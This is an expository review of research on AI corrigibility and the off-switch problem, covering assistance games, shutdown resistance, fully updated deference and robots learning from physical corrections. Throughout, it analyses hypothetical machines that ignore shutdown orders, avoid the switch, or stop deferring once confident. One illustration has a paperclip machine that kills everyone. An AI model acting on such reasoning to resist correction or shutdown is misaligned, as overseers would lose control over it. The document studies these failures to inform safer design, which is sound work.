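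If the robot has the right model, some disobedience is good for the human. Milli and colleagues prove that in every round, an optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that follows all orders. In the long run, the optimal robot disobeys only mistaken orders, and the worse the human is at giving orders, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience.

When the robot's model had fewer features than the human's values, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could earn less than a robot that did as it was told. Extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the maximum advantage in the end.

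If the robot's model is missing features, it can't represent the person's true values, so the robot settles on the closest wrong hypothesis and treats orders that this hypothesis can't explain as human error. A model with extra features can still represent the true values by giving those features a weight of zero. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

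A robot can use a simple check for missing features. If it has the right features, it should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of weights. So the robot obeys for ten rounds, then calculates what fraction of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If the fraction is low, it infers that a feature may be missing and stays obedient. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

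### A sign error in the reward function

A programmer can also give the machine the right hypotheses about what people value and then make a mistake in the code that turns them into rewards. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds a set of small games around such a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.)

In these games, the human's values depend on a single number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ, but the machine has the correct prior. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, its code mistakenly has 2 + 52θ instead, and the machine assigns no probability to such an error.

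| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty code | 2 | 54 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The human recommends an action before the machine chooses. A working machine uses the recommendation to infer θ and then acts well. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. If θ is 1, the payoff is −50, which happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5. No case is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does, and her best possible average is −1.05.

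Now suppose the human can order a shutdown after the machine has started on the risky path but before the harm occurs. The machine treats the order as evidence about θ, and it assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. According to the faulty code, shutting down is bad if θ is 0 and much worse if θ is 1. The machine can therefore explain the order only as a random choice, which is equally likely in both cases, so its probabilities for θ don't change and it carries on. Convincing it that θ is 1 would make things worse, because it would then expect a value of 54 from carrying on.

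Carey's 10% is arbitrary, and the average depends heavily on it. If 5% of machines had a sign error, the human would gain about 0.2 on average, but that gain would come entirely from the machines that work. However rare the error is, the off switch does nothing in the machines that have it, which are the only ones where she needs it.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes milder failures of deference. When the machines in its examples ignore a shutdown order, they mostly pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to go ahead with the plan that the human rejected. Carey's faulty machine does go ahead with the rejected plan. The difference is that the essay's machines have a correct picture of what people might value. A commenter on the essay thought this was the assumption to worry about, and argued that human error does little harm as long as the machine knows exactly how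 people err and its prior covers their actual values.

### Why the usual patches fail

Carey judges the machine by four conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for a *corrigible* system, meaning one that accepts correction. Such a system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands. The faulty machine violates the first condition, and attempted repairs conflict with the others.

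The simplest patch is to hard-code obedience to shutdown orders and change nothing else. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This works only if the machine has to pass through a stage where she can reach the button. If it has another route, the faulty machine takes it, because it assigns some probability to her ordering a shutdown by mistake and so has an incentive to prevent the press. Carey counts this against the fourth condition too, since a machine could also avoid the button by turning itself into one without a button.

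Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then both the faulty machine and the working one shut down, and the human gets nothing from either.

A subtler remedy is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. When the machine shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid the button. In Carey's simple version, the human can stop the machine if bypassing the button would slightly reduce its reward. But if bypassing the button brings even a small gain, perhaps because the machine can use the button's parts for something else, the machine does so and the human again can't stop it.

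Designers could continually adjust the compensating reward so that shutting down and avoiding the button always have equal value for the machine. The machine then often has no preferred action. If designers break these ties in the human's favour, it defers to her on everything that affects the chance of a shutdown, which leaves little point in making it autonomous. Carey leaves open whether a better version of indifference exists.

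The check that Milli and colleagues devised fails for a different reason. Suppose the human repeatedly orders a good action rather than a bad one, but the machine's model of the world treats the two as the same action, and the machine always performs the bad version. The machine predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check and keeps performing the bad action forever. If the good action was to shut down, the machine will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

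### Relying on one small component

Carey replies to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an off switch is for emergencies in which every other safeguard has failed. Their theorem guarantees protection if the prior and the reward function contain no serious errors, which is when people need the switch least.

Carey would rather depend on one small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override whatever the rest of the machine is doing. The module should be simple enough for programmers to verify its code rigorously. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a machine is feasible within the assistance-game framework but does not construct one.

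Making a machine obey shutdown orders is easier than making sure it doesn't avoid receiving them. The hard-coded machine obeyed every shutdown order it received, but it still caused the loss of 50 once it could avoid receiving one. Verifying the override module does not verify the incentives of the rest of the system, which come from the same reward function that may contain the error. The proposal does narrow the problem, because designers only have to get the machine's incentives toward one component right, rather than all of human values.

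*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) pursues a similar idea. It specifies a small set of utilities in advance and shows that they are enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. The set-up includes a test of whether the switch still works, meaning that the machine ends up off if it waits and the human replies "off". A designer can specify this test much more easily than a complete theory of what people value, although the machine still needs an accurate model of what its actions do.

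### A machine with the right goal may still not wait

A machine can fail to defer even when nothing is wrong with it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the rational human, but lets each player see things that the other can't.

In their main example a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code (written for 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0), and only the machine knows which. If they don't run the code, the result is worth 0. If they run it, the payoffs are:

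| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is as likely to lose 5 as to gain 3, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. The players can raise it to 7/4, more than with any other pair of policies, if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code without asking is worth the risk because it gains 3 or loses 1, while modern code crashes the computer if it runs on the wrong system.

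Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make the machine defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy is for the machine to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but gives her fewer chances to say no. Giving the machine less information, or letting it send her a short message first, can also make it ask less often. A best policy in which the machine always asks is guaranteed only if the human sees everything the machine sees or the machine can tell her all of it.

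These machines bypass the human to benefit her by her own standards, but an outside observer would see the same behavior from a machine with a faulty reward function. Garber and colleagues also assume that both players share a correct prior and a common understanding of the game and its payoffs. Suppose the machine has one payoff wrong, and running legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of −20 instead of −1. The policies that were worth 7/4 now average −3. If the machine asked the human every time, she would refuse every time and lose nothing.

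### Noisy choices and a known prior

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a learning step that the original off-switch game left out. In their version, the human first compares pairs of options and tells the machine which option in each pair she prefers. She makes mistakes, mainly when the two options are nearly equal in value. The machine estimates her utility function from these answers and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her.

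If she makes mistakes and the machine is certain of her utility function, deferring is never the best choice. It is always best when the machine is uncertain and she makes no mistakes. With both mistakes and uncertainty, the machine has to weigh her mistakes against its own uncertainty, as in the example with e. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Machines that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and the three approximate methods for calculating that uncertainty gave similar results.

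This is useful advice for designers, but it doesn't deal with Carey's problem. The prior and the amount of noise in the human's choices are common knowledge in the model, so the machine cannot be wrong about either. Benavoli and colleagues do identify one way a real machine could misjudge the noise. People sometimes can't compare two options, such as one that is better for their health and another that is better for their career. If they are forced to choose, they may answer differently on different days. A machine that assumes they have a single scale of value will treat this inconsistency as error, and will have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people decline to choose.

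For shutdown orders, they propose something closer to Carey's module. An order to shut down would take absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could compensate for disobeying it. They acknowledge that this priority would be hard to learn from preference data, which suggests that designers would have to build it in.

### Recent algorithms and what they assume

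For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the design. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the rewards and the human's next moves, and plans ahead using those predictions.

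A simulated human working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the human needed only 158, and together they completed about 80%. An assistant trained by a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses mostly lost points. The new assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. It responded to correction as well. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

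The assistant still depends on a correct prior, although the human doesn't need to know it. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its training houses. A player who wanted a maze would have a goal outside that distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that the assistant needs an accurate human model, and put considerable effort into building one from records of how people play.

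Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can resist correction even when the true goal is in its prior. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the human going first. The human wants either both new blocks at the side (the first shape) or one at the side and one on top (the second). An ordinary robot interprets her move as if she were building alone. Someone building the first shape alone would always start at the side, while someone building the second would be equally likely to start with either block. A block at the side therefore doubles the robot's odds that she wants the first shape.

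If the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, doubling the odds isn't enough. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the wrong shape, so she has no move that would correct it.

The proposed robot assumes that the human chooses her move with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the second shape, she would start on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants the first. With fully rational players, the robot becomes certain of the right goal after one move, however low a prior it gave that goal, as long as it wasn't zero. The formal model still has both players know the prior, but in this example a badly weighted prior does no damage. Leaving her goal out of the prior would do damage, and so would pairing the robot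 with a human who doesn't know the convention. If she wants the second shape but starts at the side, the robot becomes certain that she wants the first and puts its block in the wrong place.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, do without the prior. Their human and assistant play many rounds, and the human's preferences can change from one round to the next in any sequence, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the players do. The assistant sees only the human's actions. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

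An assistant of this kind has no theory of human values that could be wrong, but the human has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the assistant has to see the true reward after every round. Seeing the reward would eventually expose a sign error like the one in Carey's games, but only after the machine had taken the risky action and the human had lost 50.

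## Why deference ends when the agent has finished learning

The machine in the off-switch game waits because the human knows whether its plan is good and it does not. But the whole purpose of a value learner is to find out what people want. Once it has done so, or believes it has, it no longer has that reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has pressed this objection under the name "fully updated deference". The standard account is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, and the argument runs as follows:

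1. A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it only while they know something about that goal that it doesn't.
2. What people say and do reveals what they know. Otherwise the machine would have no reason to trust their decision to stop it.
3. A capable machine can therefore expect to learn what they know by watching them.
4. Once it has learned all it can, people have nothing to add, and it stops deferring.
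5. The machine can foresee this. If it lets people shut it down now, it will never act on what it would have learned, so it may resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

How bad this is depends on what the machine learns. Let V be people's true values, treated for simplicity as a utility function. Let T be the target of the machine's learning, the utility function it would maximise after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably get. If some doubt remains that no evidence can settle, the machine averages over the possibilities, so T is still one fixed function. The gap between the two is

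gap = V(best outcome by V) − V(best outcome by T)

where "best" means the best the machine can bring about. The gap is what people lose, by their own standards, when the machine maximises T. V and T can disagree about any number of mediocre outcomes without creating a gap, as long as they agree on the best one.

### Confidence and deference

With the payoffs used earlier for the off-switch game (10 for a good plan and −10 for a bad one), waiting is better than acting by 10(1 − p − e), where p is the machine's confidence in its plan and e is the human's error rate. As the machine grows more confident, it tolerates fewer errors:

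| Machine's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A person who errs 10% of the time keeps her veto when the machine is 80% confident but loses it when the machine is 95% confident, even though her judgement hasn't changed. When the machine is 99% confident, even a person who never errs adds only 0.1 in expected value, so the machine stops asking her if asking reduces expected value by more than that.

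Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Learning shrinks σ², which shrinks the first term. The second term remains as long as she might overrule a correct guess by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* notes that the machine may be faster and more rational than the human, whose advantage is that she knows the utility function. She loses that advantage as the machine learns the function.

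### The option to stay on and learn

The last step of the argument is that an agent can resist even before it has finished learning. Arbital illustrates this with three possible utility functions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) adapts the example so that people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that blue paperclips are wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50% each.

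Suppose the machine thinks two products are equally likely to be the right one. It could achieve 100 by making the right product and nothing by making the wrong one, while people left to themselves would achieve 60. Guessing has an expected value of 50, and so does making half of each. Shutting down is worth 60, so the machine shuts down, even though it thinks people are much less capable than it is. The case for shutdown gets stronger with more hypotheses. If a hundred products were equally likely to be right, guessing would have an expected value of 1.

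However, the machine could also refuse to shut down, watch people until it knows what they want, and then make it. If it finds the right product with probability q, this plan is worth 100q in expectation, which beats shutting down whenever q is above 0.6. A longer list of hypotheses helps people here only if it makes their wishes harder to discover.

In the original off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that if the robot has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

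Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, responded in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. He argued that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the machine would announce it and let the human veto it, unless it was already certain what she would decide. Whether the machine accepts the veto depends on how it interprets it. In the example, pressing the switch means only that blue paperclips are wrong. The machine would comply if it took the press to mean "shutting down is better than anything you would do next, including watching us." But it can interpret the press that way only if it assigns some probability to values under which its staying on does harm. If it has considered only paperclips and staples, it will attribute a second press to human error, much as Carey's machine with the sign error did.

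### Learning the right thing and learning the wrong thing

Suppose two machines are each 95% confident in their plans, and each serves a person who misjudges 10% of the plans she reviews. A good plan is worth 10 to her, a bad plan −10, and a plan she blocks 0. Both machines stop asking her because they calculate that acting without her approval has a higher expected value. The first machine is well calibrated, so 95% of these plans are good, and she gets 9 on average instead of the 8.5 she would get if it asked. The second has learned her values wrongly, so only 40% of its plans are good, and she gets −2 on average instead of 3. Since both machines do the same calculation and stop deferring at the same point, she can't tell from their behaviour which one she has.

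The well-calibrated machine is the harmless case, because nobody needs the off switch when the gap between V and T is zero. Milli and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a robot with the right model became less obedient as it learned.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the harmful case with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them shut it down because they know the colour and it doesn't. The machine asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was eager to learn what people wanted, but its uncertainty covered only one detail of a worthless goal.

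Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people would lose if an agent maximised the wrong function. Russell pointed out that if people still got 99.9% of what the right function would give them, they would probably be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky worried that every learning rule anyone knows how to state leads to a target whose best outcome destroys everything people value. Russell's argument requires the loss to be small, which a small error in the utility function does not guarantee. If people's lives are good only when they are both healthy and free, a function that omits only freedom may have a best outcome in which nobody is free, and so nobody's life is good.

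### Keeping the machine uncertain

Arbital argues that designers can't preserve deference by making sure that the machine never finishes learning, because each way of doing this also removes the machine's reason to defer. If the machine believes that it can't discover the right utility function by observation, it has no reason to accept shutdown, which it does only because it thinks people's actions are a good guide to that function. If it believes that people's behaviour is ambiguous because that behaviour is fairly good under every remaining hypothesis, it could probably do something that is better still under all of them. If its doubts have no connection with human behaviour, people know nothing that would help it, so it averages over its hypotheses and acts.

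Repairing the learning rule is difficult for the same reason. A new rule would lead to a target other than T, so a machine with the old rule has the same incentive to resist it as a machine with a fixed goal has to resist a new goal.

Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be no easier to correct than one that had been given T from the start, because if people can predict where its learning will end, so can the machine. This seems right about shutdown but too strong about everything else. A machine may know that it will eventually want to run things without interference and still not know what it will want to do. Until it does, it has reason to ask people questions and avoid irreversible steps, as Russell said it would, but it can ask those questions without letting people turn it off.

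Uncertainty would produce lasting deference only if the machine took an attempted shutdown as evidence that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has allowed for that evidence. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Each choice gives him a reason to change it. Likewise, every conclusion the machine reached about its goal would have to give it a reason to reject that conclusion, with shutdown as the one exception. Nobody has shown how to give a machine such a belief.

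### Whether the problem is only a bad prior

Ivan Vendrov objects that the argument adds little to what supporters of value learning already accept. He argues that the example works because the machine gives people's true values a probability of zero, which everyone agrees would be disastrous. If V is among the hypotheses, either the machine is right that shutdown would be bad by V, and people should be glad that it stays on, or it is mistaken, and more capable machines should make fewer mistakes. Vendrov sees two remaining problems: the difficulty of writing a good prior and the competitive disadvantage of building machines that keep their beliefs accurate. Russell similarly objected that the paperclip machine could exist only if someone had given it a prior in which people want nothing but paperclips.

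The weak point is the claim about capability. A more capable machine will make fewer factual mistakes, but the learning rule defines what counts as a mistake about values. If the rule treats people's protests as a bias to correct for, a more capable machine will correct for them more thoroughly. Including V among the hypotheses does not prevent this, because a bad model of humans can lower V's probability.

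Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that the central issue in the argument is the need for a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. He thought the argument mattered because it shows that uncertainty about utility doesn't remove this need. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to find, and they want machines that accept correction so that they can manage without one. Christiano also doubted that such uncertainty would prevent the worst disasters, since the fact that people don't want to be murdered is not a subtle one about human preferences.

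Vendrov seems right that the argument doesn't refute value learning, and Yudkowsky accepted in the exchange with Russell that a perfect learning rule would produce a machine nobody needed to stop. But an off switch is meant for the case where the rule is imperfect. An agent's uncertainty about human values may still be useful for a while. If the end of learning is far off, or if the study of human thinking keeps pace with AI, each generation of machines could have a good enough account of human values for what it can do.

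### What a protest can teach the machine

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. A request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so a machine that updates on the request may prefer to comply. For example, suppose staying on is worth 40 points more than shutting down if no catastrophe is coming, and 10,000 points less if the machine is about to cause one. If the machine puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, staying on is better by about 30 points on average. If people are twenty times as likely to order a shutdown when a catastrophe is coming, their order raises that chance to about 2%, and staying on becomes worse by about 157 points.

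The calculation depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure. A machine that has finished learning may put it at one in a billion, and then a twentyfold increase makes no difference. Thorstad grants that machines might not comply if they are badly confused about human preferences or don't care about them, but thinks that anyone who expects such machines needs to argue for that expectation. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons for doubt: a machine might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

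But if people keep rejecting a plan that the machine was sure they would welcome, their behaviour may eventually have a probability of one in a billion given everything the machine believes. Some defenders of value learning argue that a good Bayesian would then suspect that it is missing a hypothesis and look for one.

Bayes' rule does this only if the prior includes a catch-all hypothesis, "none of my accounts of human values is right", with a probability above zero and some prediction of what people would do if it were true. Suppose the catch-all starts at one in a million and gives each protest a probability of 50%, while the machine's favoured account gives it 1%. Each protest multiplies the odds in favour of the catch-all by 50, so after four protests it is about six times as likely as the favoured account.

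This works only if no more probable hypothesis explains the protests equally well. Suppose the machine also gives a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that its account is right but people are confused about this particular plan. If confused people would protest just as often as people with a valid objection, this hypothesis starts a thousand times more probable than the catch-all and stays that way however many times people protest. To change the ratio, people would have to do something that confused people rarely do, such as explain their objection and answer the machine's questions about it. The prior must therefore also contain a model of human behavior that includes the differences between informed and confused objections.

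Designers must also specify what the machine should do if the catch-all is true. "None of the above" is not a utility function and doesn't rank actions, so they must add that letting people decide is the best response. They would then be building in deference by hand, and if they make the catch-all too probable, the machine will ask about everything.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Several recent proposals build in deference from the start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and proposes a method meant to make a machine with any goal accept changes to that goal. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one small game, an agent can press a button to get three extra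 moves, which it can use to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but theirs chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would do so even if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up too much performance without better evidence that machines would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the machine five separate utilities in strict order of priority. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it as provably meeting the criteria for corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences.

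| Utility, in order of priority | How the machine scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0, or less if it changes the chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | 0, or as low as −1 if it changes how achievable a range of other goals are |
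| The task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the result is |

The machine multiplies each score by a weight, α₁ to α₅, and maximises the total. The weights must be far enough apart that gains lower down can't make up for a loss higher up. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

The weight α₂ is absent because waiting never affects the switch. Suppose B is 10, the caution score is always 0 or −1, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The worst possible result of waiting, with a lie, a side effect and a disastrous outcome, is 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. The best possible result of acting without approval is −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. The machine therefore waits even if it is 99% sure of its plan and the human errs 20% of the time. Waiting for her would lose it 1.9 points on the task, as in the off-switch game, but acting without her would lose it 86 on deference.

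Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such a machine always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and does as well at its task as these priorities allow. The result holds however often the human errs and whatever each side can see, but it assumes that the task utility has a limit. The rules of the game also guarantee that the machine goes off when the human replies "off", so the proof shows that the machine will ask, while its compliance with the answer is assumed.

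The absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues give to shutdown orders needs no such limit, because it involves no finite weights.

A machine that always asks can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so she gets −2 every time. To prove that she does not lose on average, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is worth at least zero on average and that she orders it whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what she has seen and heard. This design therefore depends on the human having good enough judgement to be deferred to, whereas the concern in the off-switch game was whether the machine had good enough beliefs to defer.

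The guarantee weakens when the machine has to learn the five utilities from data. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning, but the learning error must be small in every possible situation, including those missing from the training data. Over many rounds, the proof also requires each safety margin to exceed anything the machine could gain or lose later. Raising the weight on deference can't achieve this if a reward one step away counts for at least half as much as a reward now, because the possible later losses of deference grow at least as fast as the weight. Nayebi suggests capping rewards in such cases. They matter because any machine that plans far ahead must give weight to later rewards. If somebody tampers with the machine, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, although checks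 over a limited number of steps are feasible.

Value learning still has to supply the task utility. If it supplies a bad one, the machine proposes bad plans and waits for approval, and people have to notice the flaws. An error like Carey's would do much less damage in the task utility than in the off-switch game, because a vigilant human could reject the risky action before it began. The same error in the deference utility would give the machine 43 points for acting without approval and take away 43 for asking.

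## Robots corrected about things they cannot represent

A missing value hypothesis can also cause trouble in an ordinary household task. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that passes too close to a person while carrying a cup to a table. She pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's objective includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people, so the robot cannot represent what she wants. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table and changes its path accordingly.

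This mistake follows from the usual learning rule. The robot gives each path a cost, θ·Φ(path), where Φ lists the path's features, such as its total height above the table, and θ lists how much each feature matters. It follows the cheapest path. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path she was pushing it towards and shifts the weights to favour that path:

new θ = θ − α × [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

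Here α is the step size. Almost any push changes some feature on the robot's list, so the robot learns something about that feature even if the person had something else in mind.

### Judging how rational the person seems

The remedy starts from a common human model, in which people tend to choose low-cost paths but make mistakes:

P(path | θ, β) = e^(−β × cost of this path) / Σ e^(−β × cost of each possible path)

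The number β measures how rational the person appears. At β = 0 she picks paths at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with θ. If the right hypothesis is on the robot's list, some θ will make her behaviour look rational, so if she looks irrational under every θ, the right hypothesis may be missing.

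When a person demonstrates a task by guiding the arm from start to finish, the robot can apply Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once:

P(θ, β | path) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

For example, suppose the robot thinks the person cares about either keeping the cup low or keeping it away from a laptop, with equal probability. Three paths are possible.

| Path | Cost if she cares about height | Cost if she cares about the laptop |
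|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Wide of her body | 1 | 2 |

She in fact cares about her body and demonstrates the third path. With β fixed at 3, this path has a probability of 4.5% under the height hypothesis and 0.24% under the laptop hypothesis, so the robot becomes 95% sure that she cares about height. Suppose instead that the robot starts out thinking β is equally likely to be 3 or 0. A person with β at 0 chooses at random and would take the third path a third of the time, far more often than under either hypothesis with β at 3. The robot therefore becomes 93% sure that β is 0, and its confidence in the height hypothesis rises only from 50% to 53%.

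This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare the push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two directions and the robot knows only about height. If she pushes down with a force of 2 and sideways with a force of 0.5, the estimate is 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. If she pushes down with a force of 2 and sideways with a force of 8, it is 2 / (2 × 64), or about 0.016. Nobody who only wanted the cup lower would waste that much effort.

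The robot then uses this estimate to work out w, the probability that the push was about a feature it knows, and scales its learning to match:

new θ = θ − α × w × [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

The robot multiplies the usual change in a weight by w, so a change of 0.5 becomes 0.05 when w is 0.1. To set w, people must first give the robot examples of pushes whose purpose is already known, including corrections it would misunderstand.

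### Results with pushes and demonstrations

To collect those examples, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm once as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's height, tilt or distance from the person. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers calculated afterwards what β would have been for robots that represented different features. It was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot did not represent still noticeably changed the features it did, so a robot with the usual rule would have learned the wrong things from them.

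In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that learned as it went. Each person used both the usual rule and the new one. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's objective included the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks.

| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature present |
|---|---|---|
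| Gap between the robot's path and the ideal one | Smaller with the new rule (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with the new rule (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

The participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding the task or completing it, which is unsurprising, since a robot that avoids learning the wrong thing still doesn't know what the person wants. The study found no significant disadvantage to the new rule when the robot's objective was adequate, although with 12 people it could have missed a small one. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers told people what to correct and had calibrated the robot on similar pushes.

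*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right hypothesis with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, it correctly spread its probability over all its hypotheses and gave most of it to the lowest values of β.

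### What a low score can mean

Two further tests in the 2020 study went less well. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but they started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From such a path, the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop. It lacked the right hypothesis but did not detect this, because a wrong one explained the behaviour well enough. Other participants ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together.

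In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot could represent. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance. As a result, a single demonstration did not clearly identify the right hypothesis, though all 12 together did. The people had a reasonable idea of what "close to the table" meant, but the formula did not match it.

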